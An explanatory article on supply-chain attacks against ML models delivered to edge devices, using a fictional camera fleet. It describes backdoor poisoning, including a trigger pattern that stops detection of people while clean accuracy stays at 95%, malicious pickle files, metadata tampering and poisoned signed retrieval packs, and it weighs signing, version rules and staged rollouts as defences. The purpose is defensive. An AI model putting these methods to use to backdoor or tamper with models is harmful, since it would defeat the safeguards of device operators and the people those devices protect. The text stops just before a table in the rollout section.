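# Supply-chain compromise of machine learning models delivered to edge devices through updates

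## How a model travels from training to a device

A supply-chain compromise of a machine learning model is an attack on the data, software, files or services that a manufacturer uses to build and deliver the model. The manufacturer unknowingly passes the compromised model on to its customers. Edge devices, such as phones, cameras, vehicle computers and microcontrollers (single-chip computers with very little memory), run models locally. Their makers usually train one model on central machines, package it, and install the same file on every device through an update service. A flaw that enters before packaging therefore reaches every device that takes updates from the same operator.

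Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, an overview of edge AI security, that training a model usually takes more computing power than an edge device has, while running the finished model takes far less. Models are therefore usually trained elsewhere and then sent to the device. Wingarz and colleagues add that deployed models need updates because of concept drift, the growing gap between the world and the model's training data. For example, a camera model trained on summer pictures may do worse in snow. In *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite an industry estimate of about 2 billion installations of very small models in 2022 and a projection of 11 billion for 2027.

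### One model for a million cameras

A fictional company has sold one million security cameras. Each camera runs a person-detection model, which takes a picture and returns "person" or "no person". If the answer is "person", the camera sends an alert to its owner.

The model consists of a fixed sequence of calculations and a set of numbers, called weights, that those calculations use. Training sets the weights. The company's model has 500,000 weights and goes through the following steps, which make up the update pipeline.

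1. Data collection. Staff gather pictures from test cameras, public datasets and the web, and label each one "person" or "no person".
2. Training. The engineers download a base model that someone else has already trained on a large general collection of images. They then fine-tune it, which means that they continue the training on their own pictures.
3. Evaluation. They run the model on 10,000 labelled pictures that they kept out of the training. It gets 9,500 right, a score of 95%.
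4. Conversion and quantization. After training, each weight takes up 32 bits, so the weights fill 2 megabytes. A converter rewrites the model in the format that the camera reads and stores each weight in 8 bits, which brings the size down to 500 kilobytes. Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantization, and it works by rounding. With a step size of 0.01, the converter stores a weight of 0.237 as the whole number 24, and the camera reads it back as 0.24.
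5. Packaging. A build server combines the weights with their settings, such as the picture size and the confidence needed for an alert. The result is the model image, the file that every camera installs unchanged. The server also writes a manifest, a list of the update's files with their version, the conditions for installing them and a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes).
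6. Signing. A signing service signs the manifest with a private key that only the company holds.
7. Upload. The company places the image and the manifest on its update server.
8. Download. Each camera contacts the server from time to time and fetches the new version over an encrypted connection.
9. Verification and activation. The camera checks the signature with the company's public key, compares the hashes, stores the image and switches to the new model.

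*OTA-TinyML* (Sudharsan, Breslin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for the delivery end of this pipeline. Converted models sit on a web server, and microcontroller boards fetch them over HTTPS, store them in flash memory or on a card, and load them when an application needs them. The system was tested on seven boards. Its models for detecting a person in a picture took up between 273 and 529 kilobytes after 8-bit quantization, close to the size in the camera example. They scored 76% to 82%, so the company's 95% is generous. In the basic design, the boards store a model directly after downloading it. The article advises manufacturers to use signatures, but a company that copied the basic design would have to add the signature check itself.

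### A backdoored model that scores 95%

Poisoning means altering the training data or the training process so that the resulting model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it data poisoning when the attacker controls some of the training data, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the model and its parameters. The earliest poisoning attacks made a model worse at everything, which its maker can usually see in ordinary test scores.

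A backdoor is harder to notice. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. Suppose that an attacker wants to walk past the company's cameras without causing an alert. The attacker slips several hundred pictures into the training set, showing people in jackets with a particular printed pattern, all labelled "no person". Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on every picture it receives, these included. The model learns to detect people, and it also learns to ignore anyone who wears the pattern. (An experiment called BadNets first showed this kind of attack in 2017, with a small patch in the corner of an image.)

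Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The backdoored model gets 9,500 of the company's 10,000 test pictures right, the same as an untouched model, so its clean accuracy is 95%. It misses the person in all 1,000 pictures of people in the patterned jacket, so its attack success rate is 100%. An untouched model, at its 5% error rate, would miss about 50 of those people, so the backdoor causes the other 950 misses.

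The test set would be unlikely to expose the backdoor even if a few of its pictures happened to show the pattern. If five of the 10,000 did, errors would rise from 500 to about 505, and the score would fall from 95.00% to 94.95%. Drawing a different set of 10,000 pictures would typically move the score by about 0.2 percentage points, so nobody would find the drop suspicious. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) conclude more generally, in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, that accuracy on held-out samples cannot reveal a backdoor, because the backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears.

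Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters so that an untampered model gets them wrong. The alteration depends on the model, and usually on the individual picture too. Gao and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker can pick any convenient trigger and use it on any input, and that such triggers are more robust to changes in viewpoint and lighting.

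According to NIST, backdoor poisoning is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Someone therefore has to show the trigger pattern to the camera. This is easy with a security camera, and the same jacket bearing the pattern would work on all one million of them. A date can also serve as a trigger, but only if the model receives it, for example as a time stamp printed into the picture, or if code around the model reads the clock.

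### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can compromise the model in a different way at each stage of the pipeline. The last column of the table applies if the company notices nothing before release.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | Does the tampered image pass the camera's signature check? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A way to add or alter some training pictures | Yes |
| Base model | A published model that the company decides to use | Yes |
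| Training code | Control of a library, script or contractor involved in training | Yes |
| Converter | Control of the conversion tool or the machine that runs it | Yes |
| Signing service | The private key, or the ability to submit a file for signing | Yes |
| Repository | Write access to the update server | No, unless it is an old image that the company once signed |
| Network | A position between camera and server, and a way around the encryption | No, with the same exception |
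| Device | Physical access to a camera, or remote control of it | The attacker can switch the check off on that camera |

An attacker can poison training data without any access to the company. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace the pictures there. The dataset's publisher can counter this by supplying hashes of the original files, provided that people check their downloads against them. An attacker who cannot control the labels has a harder job and typically needs more poisoned samples.

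The base model gives an attacker a similar opening, with more control. Gao and colleagues describe one route in which the attacker downloads a popular clean model, retrains it on pictures that contain a trigger to add a backdoor, and publishes the altered copy. The camera company then fine-tunes that copy without knowing about the backdoor. Whether the backdoor survives depends on the attack and the fine-tuning, but researchers have built some that do.

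An attacker who tampers with a shared library used in training doesn't need to see the company's pictures or its model design. Gao and colleagues consider this the route that requires the least of an attacker and could affect the most victims. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) lists real incidents of this general type, including a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, that exposed users' login keys. The attackers stole keys rather than backdooring a model, but the incident shows that attackers can get into the software that model builders install. A contractor paid to do the training has even more freedom. The work is also difficult to check afterwards because, as NIST notes, the randomness in training makes the training program harder to verify.

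The converter comes after evaluation in the company's pipeline. If the engineers test only the 32-bit model, nobody has tested the file that the cameras will run. Even an uncompromised converter changes the weights slightly by rounding them, so a small difference between the two versions would not raise suspicion. The engineers can close this gap by repeating the evaluation on the finished image, but they still won't know which trigger to test for.

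Later in the process, the attacker has to get past the signature. Sudharsan and colleagues list the main dangers at this stage as someone swapping the file in transit or tricking the device into going back to an older version with known flaws (a rollback attack). They also warn that outdoor cameras and video doorbells are easy to open, after which an attacker can read the memory and extract keys. If a camera holds only the company's public key, the attacker can't use it to sign new updates, but if all the cameras share a secret, stealing one could let the attacker target the whole fleet.

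NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The documented cases it gives involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware classification service, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders submitted. The camera company's training is closed to outsiders, so an attacker would have to get in through its suppliers.

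### Bad code, bad weights and swapped files

People often use "malicious model" for three different problems, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

An attacker can put malicious code inside a model file. Python's pickle format, which many tools use to save models, stores a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, explain that one of these instructions can call any function with any arguments. A call added by an attacker runs as soon as someone loads the file. They examined 12,973 models from the public repository Hugging Face and found 14 malicious files, nine of which opened a remote connection to the victim's command line. The weights in such a file can still be good. In the camera example, the victim would probably be the engineer's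 computer or the build server, because a small camera does not run Python.

Safer file formats reduce this risk. Safetensors, for example, stores the weights but not the model's structure, so there is nothing to execute. Formats that store a complete model offer weaker protection. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading tools that handle complete models and are advertised as secure. Each flaw let an attacker run code of their choice through a crafted file.

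The backdoor in the camera model consists of ordinary numbers in the weights, with no code or suspicious function calls, so a safetensors file can carry it as well as a pickle file can. For this reason, NIST says that scanning model files helps with some supply-chain risks but that finding poisoned models requires new methods.

The third problem is replacement in transit, where the company builds a good image but someone substitutes another file between the server and the camera. A signature check works well here because the substituted file does not match the signed manifest. The check still accepts a poisoned image that the company signed itself.

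The network equipment company Cisco (2025) groups the threats in a similar way. Its list of 22 supply-chain threats has separate groups for flaws in file formats, tampering with data or weights, compromised dependencies and distribution, and threats that arise while the system runs. A real attack could involve more than one group. For example, code hidden in a downloaded base model could run on the build server and poison the next training job there, so that the final image would contain poisoned weights but no malicious code.

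Settings need protection as well. The attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* changes the wrapper code and metadata that come with a model but leaves its weights untouched. On the camera, an attacker could raise the confidence needed for an alert from 50% to 99.9%. Most alerts would stop, and a comparison of the weights would show no change.

### How a model update differs from a code update

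A maker can send out a new model without changing the firmware, the permanent software that operates the device. Sudharsan and colleagues found that the interpreter, the small program that runs the model, works the same way whether developers build the model into the application or load it from a separate file. This makes frequent updates practical, but it also means that a safeguard for firmware may not cover the model. Secure boot, for instance, checks the software that starts the device but not a model file in separate storage, unless the maker extends the check.

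The camera's behaviour can then change completely while its code stays the same. An engineer who compares the firmware before and after the update will find no difference, even if the new model fails to detect anyone wearing a certain jacket.

Comparing a retrained model with the previous version does little to help reviewers find a backdoor. When a programmer changes code, a colleague can read the altered lines and ask what they are for. When a company retrains a model with 500,000 weights, most of them may change slightly, and no single change would show that the model had learned to ignore a particular pattern. There is also no correct version to compare the new file against, because two honest training runs on the same pictures can produce different weights. Reviewers therefore have to judge the update by testing it, and their tests do not contain the trigger pattern.

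Memory limits which models a small device can take in an update and whether it has room to keep the previous version. In tests by Sudharsan and colleagues, the board with the least working memory, 192 kilobytes, could run only the two smallest models, of 18 and 19 kilobytes. The company's cameras need a megabyte of storage to hold the old and new images side by side.

That spare copy matters because power cuts and lost connections can interrupt an installation. Sudharsan and colleagues advise that a device should return to its previous image if the new one fails to start and reconnect. Devices that have no battery and run on energy they collect need further safeguards. Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss saving an update's progress as it goes and using start-up software that tolerates a failed update. None of these measures protects against a backdoor, because a poisoned model starts normally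 and reconnects on time.

Network connections also limit how quickly an update reaches devices. If all one million cameras requested the 500-kilobyte image at once, the server would have to send 500 gigabytes, so makers release updates in phases. Sudharsan and colleagues suggest that a device wait 24 hours before retrying after too many failed requests. The fleet will therefore run a mixture of versions for some time after each release, and a camera that is offline when the company withdraws a bad model will keep using it until it reconnects.

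## What signing and version rules guarantee in theory and in a device test

One million cameras can accept a new model without a technician's visit because each camera can check where the file came from. The check relies on the hashes in the manifest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing one stored weight in the camera's model from 24 to 25 produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

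The company's signing service signs the manifest with a private key, and each camera left the factory with the matching public key. If an attacker alters the update image, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the signature no longer matches the manifest.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the manifest and that the listed files have not changed since. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) explains that a checksum (a hash that a publisher posts for a download) confirms the content but not who published it. If the camera company put an unsigned hash on its update server, an attacker with write access could replace both the image and the hash.

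Kalu and Davis argue that signatures matter most when third parties handle files before they reach the user. The camera company may rent servers around the world to hold copies of the image, and an installer may carry an update on a memory card to a site without internet access. The login rules on the company's own server don't protect those copies, but the signature is delivered with them.

Signing and version rules do not test the model. The hash of poisoned weights looks like any other, and the signing service signs it. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) separates authenticity from freshness and from trust in the content, and notes that a signature covers only authenticity. An old image with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, and an image that an intruder submits to the signing service gets one too. Attackers have gained signing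 access in real attacks on ordinary software.

The table lists the entry points in the camera example. It splits some of them because a signature or record made earlier in the pipeline can sometimes expose an attack that the signature on the final image cannot.

| Attack | Does the signature on the final image stop it? | What else could stop or expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces pictures in a public dataset after its release | No | Signed hashes from the dataset's publisher |
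| The dataset contained poisoned pictures from the start | No | No signature helps |
| Someone swaps the base model on the download site | No | The base model publisher's signature |
| The base model's publisher added the backdoor | No | No signature helps |
| Someone alters a training library | No | The library's own signature, if the attacker lacks its key |
| Someone runs a different converter | No | A signed record of each build step |
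| An intruder submits an image for signing | No | A rule that two people must approve, or a public log of signatures |
| Someone replaces the image on the update server or in transit | Yes | |
| Someone sends an old image that the company once signed | No | A version rule |
| Someone changes the image in the camera's storage | Only if the camera checks it again | Protected storage |

The company's signature protects the image only after it is signed, so it cannot undo anything that happened during training. Suppliers' signatures protect earlier stages of the pipeline in the same way, but the company must still trust the supplier, because a publisher who backdoors a base model can sign it like any other file.

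### Signing every file in the release

A signature also protects only the files the manifest covers. The camera might read its two possible answers from a label file. An attacker who swaps the file's two lines turns every "person" into "no person" without changing the weights. If the company signs only the weights, the camera will accept the swap.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tested this gap on language and vision-language models. The researchers altered wrapper code and metadata so that each system would add a harmless message, such as a banner, to its output. In the main test, on five models, the manipulation was visible in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence. With signatures on the weights and packages but not on the wrapper and metadata, it was still visible in 75% to 82%. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to the way the systems displayed, parsed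 or filtered the output, so the drop doesn't mean that partial signing protected the unsigned files.

The researchers say that signing the complete bundle blocks the change because any alteration causes a hash mismatch. This follows from how signatures work, but it holds only against someone who lacks the signing key. A malicious developer with signing rights could sign the altered bundle. For the camera company, a complete manifest would include the weights, labels, confidence threshold, picture size and any code that processes the model's output.

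### Four roles in The Update Framework

Anyone who steals a single signing key can sign anything with it, and a signature alone doesn't show whether an update is current. The Update Framework, a specification that grew out of research on flaws in Linux package managers, addresses both problems by dividing signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small metadata file.

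- The root role lists the keys that devices should trust for the other roles. Devices ship with the root's public keys, and the owner keeps the private keys offline.
- The targets role lists the hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install. It can delegate part of this work, for example by letting one team sign models and another sign settings.
- The snapshot role lists the current version number of every targets file, including those from delegated teams.
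- The timestamp role signs a short statement containing the hash of the newest snapshot file. An automated server signs a fresh statement at regular intervals.

When a camera checks for an update, it fetches the timestamp file first. If the snapshot has changed, the camera fetches the new snapshot, then the targets metadata and finally the image. It verifies each piece before using it.

This arrangement blocks three attacks that use only genuine, signed files. Suppose the camera runs version 7 of the model. In a rollback attack, someone sends it version 5, which the company withdrew because it missed people at night. The camera refuses version 5 because its metadata has a lower version number than the metadata the camera has already received.

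In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending last week's metadata to hide version 8 from the camera. Version numbers can't reveal this, because they never decrease. But the timestamp statement has an expiry date, and once it passes, the camera can detect that its metadata is out of date. The attacker can still block the connection to prevent the camera from getting the new version. The specification guarantees only that the device will detect the problem and leaves the response to the manufacturer.

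A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never current at the same time. Suppose version 8 of the model reports confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, while version 6 used 0 to 100. An attacker who pairs the new model with the old settings file, whose alert threshold is 50, silences every alert. Both files have valid signatures from the teams responsible for them. The snapshot prevents this attack because it records which versions were current together.

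The signed file size is also useful on a small device. A camera that expects 500 kilobytes can stop downloading at that limit, so an attacker can't fill its storage with an endless file.

### Two keys out of three

Each role can require signatures from several keys. The camera company could give root keys to three managers and require any two of them to sign. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent. With a single key, an attacker would have a 1% chance of gaining control that year. Requiring two of three keys lowers the chance to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

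The company also has to be able to sign updates after losing a key. If each manager has a 1% chance of losing theirs, the same calculation gives a 0.03% chance that fewer than the required two remain. Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk of theft to one in a million but raise the risk of a lockout to about 3%. These figures assume that each key is lost or stolen independently, which isn't true if all three are on one server, where one break-in would expose them together.

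If a thief takes one key, the other two managers can sign a new root file that replaces it. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, the documentation of an open-source project that uses the framework, requires the new file to have the next version number and to meet the signature thresholds of both the old root and the new one. A camera that has been offline for a year therefore works through the missed root files one at a time. The project's client stops after 32 in one session.

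Losing two keys to an attacker is far worse. The Update Framework's specification advises the owner to assume the attacker has already installed malware, and calls safe recovery nearly impossible. The specification also forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to choose files, so an attacker who steals the timestamp key from its server cannot sign a new model.

Requiring more signatures doesn't make the model itself any safer. The managers approve a hash, and if the company's tests miss the poisoning, all three will approve a poisoned model in good faith. The Update Framework treats the files it distributes as "opaque", so a camera would handle a backdoored model and a clean one the same way.

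### Two repositories for vehicles

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run functions such as the brakes and door locks. The right combination of updates differs from car to car, so the manufacturer needs a server that can choose files on demand. That server has to sign its choices automatically with a key that stays online, where an attacker could steal it. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) reports that earlier systems offered either customization for each vehicle or resilience to a break-in, but not both.

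Uptane, an adaptation of The Update Framework for vehicles, uses two repositories. The Image repository holds all the images, along with metadata signed with offline keys. The Director repository uses online keys to sign metadata that specifies which images each vehicle should install. Under full verification, a control unit checks the metadata from both repositories. An attacker who takes over the Director can choose the wrong images from those the manufacturer has signed, but cannot add a new one. The camera company would face the same problem if it sent different models to different regions or hardware versions.

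The Uptane standard allows weaker protection for control units that are too slow, or have too little memory, to check everything. These units can perform partial verification, which checks the Director's targets metadata and skips the Image repository. Uptane's deployment advice warns that an attacker who has the Director's targets key and can send traffic inside the vehicle could make such a unit install malicious software. These units also ignore root metadata, so they have "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key", according to Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0*.

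The Uptane standard assumes that an attacker may control either repository but not both. Its scope excludes malware inside a trusted package and compromise of the build system, so it does not cover a model poisoned during training. Uptane refers manufacturers to other tools for the earlier stages of the supply chain.

### Refusing old versions and returning to a good one

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a simpler version rule for small devices. Its 2021 draft, *A Firmware Manifest Information Model*, requires every manifest to contain a sequence number that only increases. Manufacturers may use the date and time in universal time as this number, so they don't have to coordinate a counter. A device stores the number of its current update and rejects any update with a lower number.

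This rule causes a problem when the newest model is the bad one. Suppose that the company releases version 8 and then finds that it fails to detect people in patterned jackets. Cameras that have installed version 8 can't go back to version 7, even though it was good. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) proposes, but does not test, a design that calls for signed models that an attacker can't roll back and a secure way for the operator to return to an earlier trusted model.

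The usual solution is to reissue the old model under a new number. The company takes the weights from version 7, adds a new manifest, and signs the package as version 9. Cameras accept it because 9 is greater than 8, while an attacker still can't install the original version 7. This fits the IETF draft, which aims to stop people from reverting an update against the responsible authority's policy. The company should also record that versions 7 and 9 contain the same weights, or engineers may mistake version 9 for a newly trained model.

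Reissuing takes time if the signing keys are offline, and two managers may have to find their keys at night while the faulty model keeps running. The company could sign a fallback package in advance, whenever it releases a new model, and keep it off the server until it is needed. A thief who stole that package could only install an older model that the company still considers good.

The camera can recover faster during the first hours after an update by using its spare copy. It can leave its stored minimum version at 7 while it tries out version 8, and raise the minimum to 8 only when the trial ends. Until then, it can return to version 7 without a download. An attacker who can make the trial fail could also force that return, but only to the previous version. A backdoor will rarely make a trial fail, so this method mostly helps with ordinary faults.

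An attacker who gets one manifest signed could give it the highest sequence number the camera can store. The camera would then treat every later update as old, including any sent as a repair. The Update Framework's specification calls this a fast-forward attack and lists it among the attacks a secure system must withstand.

None of these methods identifies a clean version. If the backdoor entered with version 5 and survived in versions 6 and 7, reissuing version 7 would deliver it again. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis observe that rolling back is the only way to revoke full model weights. To do that, a company needs to know when the backdoor entered and have a clean older model in its archive.

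### Checking at download, at boot or at each load

The camera can verify the update image at several moments, and each choice misses different attacks. A check at download stops a file that someone replaced on the server or the network. If the camera never checks again, a thief can open the camera, change the model on its memory card and put the card back, and the altered model will run.

A check at every boot catches that change only when the camera restarts. A security camera may run for months without restarting, and its software may reload the model from storage in the meantime. Checking at each load catches the change before the altered model runs, provided that the camera runs exactly the bytes it checked. If it hashes the file and then reads it from the card again, an attacker could switch the file in between.

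Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, argue for checking a model every time before use, because insiders can tamper with files after an earlier check. Larger models take longer to check. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with more than 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system moves the work to a graphics processor and checks models up to 269 times faster than a conventional baseline.

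A small camera model is much less of a problem. If GPT2-XL uses 32 bits per weight, hashing it in 26 seconds means processing about 250 megabytes per second. At that speed, hashing the camera's 500-kilobyte model would take 2 milliseconds. A camera processor 100 times slower would need about a fifth of a second, which is acceptable if the model stays in memory for days.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that the attacker has not compromised the software that performs the check. On a camera, secure boot has to protect that software, since anyone who controls it can skip the comparison. Remote attestation, in which the device sends the operator a hardware-backed report, can add evidence about what the device is running. Like a signature, the report identifies the model but doesn't show that it is sound.

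### Records of who signed and how the file was made

Long-lived private keys are awkward for the many engineers and suppliers who contribute to a model. Sigstore, a free signing system, replaces them with short-lived certificates tied to an existing login. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, describe how it works:

1. The engineer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google and receives a short-lived token.
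2. A certificate authority called Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate for one signing.
3. A tool called Cosign signs the file.
4. A public log called Rekor records the certificate and the signature. People can add entries to the log but not remove them.

Such a log, called a transparency log, cannot stop an intruder who takes over an engineer's login, but it makes the intruder's signature visible. If the camera company finds an entry from a night when nobody released anything, it can withdraw the image. This works only if someone watches the log and acts before the cameras install the update.

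Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021. Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners and found that the uneven maturity of Sigstore's parts, integration problems, privacy concerns and organizational obstacles held back adoption. They recruited the interviewees through the researchers' own contacts and referrals, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common these obstacles are.

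The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports a project that applies these ideas to signing machine learning models. A company can use a signature over a manifest of hashes to check that a base model came from the expected publisher. Gan and Ghodsi also allow a separate hash for each layer, a group of weights that the model applies together. If the camera company fine-tunes only the last layers of a base model, an auditor can confirm that the other layers still match the original, but this check would not detect a backdoor that was already in them.

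A provenance attestation is a signed statement of who produced a file, how, and from what. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) compares the main systems. With in-toto, the company writes a layout that lists the expected steps and who may perform them. Each step produces a signed record, and a verifier compares the records with the layout. If the hash of the 32-bit model in the evaluation record differs from the hash of the input in the conversion record, someone has switched the file between the two steps.

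SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the strength of such evidence. The original 2021 version ran from basic build records at Level 1 to isolated builds with two-person review at Level 4. McCann points out that SLSA doesn't cover the route from the build to the user, which an update framework handles.

Both systems would help the camera company detect an unapproved converter or training machine, but not poisoned pictures in an approved dataset. The record would still be accurate in that case, because the approved machine did use that dataset. An outsider can sometimes check ordinary software by repeating the build and comparing the results. This is harder for a model because training involves randomness, so the company has to trust the machine that wrote the record more.

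In 2026, these tools are available but unevenly used. According to McCann, the JavaScript registry npm has offered Sigstore-based attestations since 2023 and the Python registry PyPI since 2024, while Rust's package manager Cargo still has no built-in signing. Of the eight package ecosystems he compared, none required signatures from both the publisher and the registry and also enforced them on the user's side. McCann's company proposes a system that does, so his criteria favour its design. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no standard that combines provenance, version state, expiry and revocation for documents that a language model consults on an offline device.

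### A test on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested several of these rules on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer that ran language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights without network access. Before answering a question, the system searched a collection of documents and gave the most relevant passages to the model. The researchers delivered those documents in a signed update called a knowledge pack, which held a search index and 950 passages from Wikipedia articles but no model weights.

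The pack's manifest listed SHA-256 hashes, a sequence number, an expiry time, the signing key and the embedding model, which is the separate model that builds the search index. The researchers then presented 11 packs to each of two verifiers. The simple verifier accepted a signature from any key in its store and compared the file hashes. The layered verifier also required an unrevoked key, a higher sequence number, an unexpired pack and a matching embedding model.

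| Pack | Signature and hash only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current key | Accepted | Rejected |
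| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with a changed passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Poisoned pack with a valid signature | Accepted | Accepted |

The simple verifier accepted six of the nine update attacks, and the layered verifier rejected all nine. The researchers chose the nine cases, so the result doesn't mean that signatures miss two thirds of attacks in practice. Most of the result follows from the design, since a verifier that ignores version numbers will accept an old pack with a valid signature. The extra checks added almost no time. The median time for the valid pack was 4.53 milliseconds with the simple verifier and 4.55 with the layered one.

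The experiment also exposed a mistake that a specification alone would not have revealed. The first version of the layered verifier accepted a signature from any key in its store, including the revoked one, then checked whether the key named in the manifest was revoked. An attacker could sign with the revoked key, name the current key in the manifest and pass both checks. The researchers found the error during a review, changed the verifier to check the signature with the named key, and repeated all the tests. A camera maker could easily make the same mistake, so its tests should include packages that fail for exactly one reason.

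The researchers assumed but did not test that an attacker could not reset the stored sequence number, that the device activated the same bytes it had verified, and that a power cut could not leave an update half recorded. For convenience, they also generated the signing key on the device, although a real publisher would keep it elsewhere. The expiry check needs a trusted clock. Without one, the device can still reject old packs but can't tell that someone is withholding a new one.

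To make the poisoned pack, the researchers picked 30 questions that the 3-billion-weight model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated it and stated a false answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result as a new version. Both verifiers accepted it, as the researchers expected.

Correct answers fell from 30 out of 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. False passages filled an average of 2.9 of the three slots for retrieved text. A filter for irrelevant passages did not help, because text that repeats the question looks highly relevant. Further checks that the passages supported the answer caught only one of the 14 planted answers, because the false passages did support them.

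The results on signatures, versions and revoked keys should carry over to a camera model, because those checks work on bytes, whatever the files contain. The company would replace the embedding-model check with one for its own file format and hardware. The timing results are less certain to carry over, since a Raspberry Pi 5 has a much faster processor than a microcontroller.

The size of the fall, from 30 to zero, doesn't apply to backdoored model weights, because it measures how false documents affected a system that reads them when answering a question, while the weights stayed the same. The researchers ran only the targeted questions on the poisoned pack, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pack would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, as a model with a good backdoor does. The false passages were also easier to find than a backdoor would be, because an editor could have read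 all 150 before signing but couldn't check a model's weights by reading them.

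## A calculation of spread under staged rollout

A poisoned model with a valid signature passes every check in the camera's update software. A staged rollout still gives the company a chance to notice the problem before all one million cameras have the model. The company sends the update to growing shares of the fleet and looks for trouble between stages. The first small group to receive it is called the canary group.

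### How update services run the stages

Mender, which sells an update service for connected devices, gives typical settings for a staged rollout in *Managing fleets of connected devices with Phased Rollout*. Most operators use three or four phases. A common plan starts with 5% of the devices, adds 15% two days later and sends the update to the remaining 80% two days after that. The operator can abort the rollout if update failures, error rates or support requests rise.

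Amazon Web Services controls the speed of a rollout rather than the share of devices updated at each stage. In an example from its *How job configurations work*, the rollout starts at 50 devices a minute and doubles its rate once 1,000 devices have either received notice of the update or installed it. A rollout that counts notices can therefore speed up before any device has installed the update. At the top rate of 1,000 devices a minute, the camera company could reach its whole fleet in about 17 hours.

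The service can also halt a rollout automatically. The example in Amazon Web Services' *Specify job configurations by using the Amazon IoT Jobs API* cancels an update if at least 20% of completed installations have failed, but only after 100 devices have finished. Eclipse hawkBit's *Rollout Management* describes an open-source update server that starts the next group when a chosen share of the current group has installed the update, and shuts down the rollout if too many installations fail. Bosch's *Rollout management* describes the same two thresholds and an option to start each group by hand.

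These automatic rules check whether the model installs properly, and both a backdoored model and one that misses everyone in fog would pass. To catch either, the company has to choose its own health metrics, such as daily alerts per camera or the number of complaints about missed people.

Halting a rollout doesn't repair the devices that already have the update. Amazon's service cancels only installations still in the queue. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, which covers Android apps, warns that users who received a halted version stay on it. Microsoft's service for connected devices can return them to a chosen fallback version, a feature announced in *Generally available* (2022). The operator sets the number and percentage of failed devices that trigger this rollback.

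### The chance of at least one report

The following calculation is an illustration for the fictional camera company, with invented rates. It is not a published result.

Suppose *n* canary cameras run the new model for *T* days. On each camera, the fault appears *r* times a day on average. Each time, there is a probability *d* that someone notices and the company receives a report.

One camera produces an average of *rd* reports a day. If that number is small, the chance that a camera gets through one day without a report is about 1 − *rd*. There are *nT* device-days (one device running for one day), so the chance that all of them pass without a report is (1 − *rd*)^(*nT*), which is very close to exp(−*nTrd*). This gives:

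chance of at least one report ≈ 1 − exp(−*nTrd*)

The formula assumes that appearances and reports are independent. A date trigger breaks this assumption because it makes every camera fail on the same day. The formula also assumes that cameras in the canary group encounter the fault as often as other cameras do, and that the rate is constant, although a fault that depends on fog will appear more often in November. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses a related model for canary tests but allows the rate to change over time.

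For the cameras, *d* is likely to be low. A camera that misses a person sends no alert, so the owner learns of the mistake only by watching the recording or finding that something is gone. The example uses 0.1, which may be too high.

### Four stages for one million cameras

The company releases its new model to 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of the fleet, spending one day at each stage. The table gives the chance that the company has received at least one report by the end of each day.

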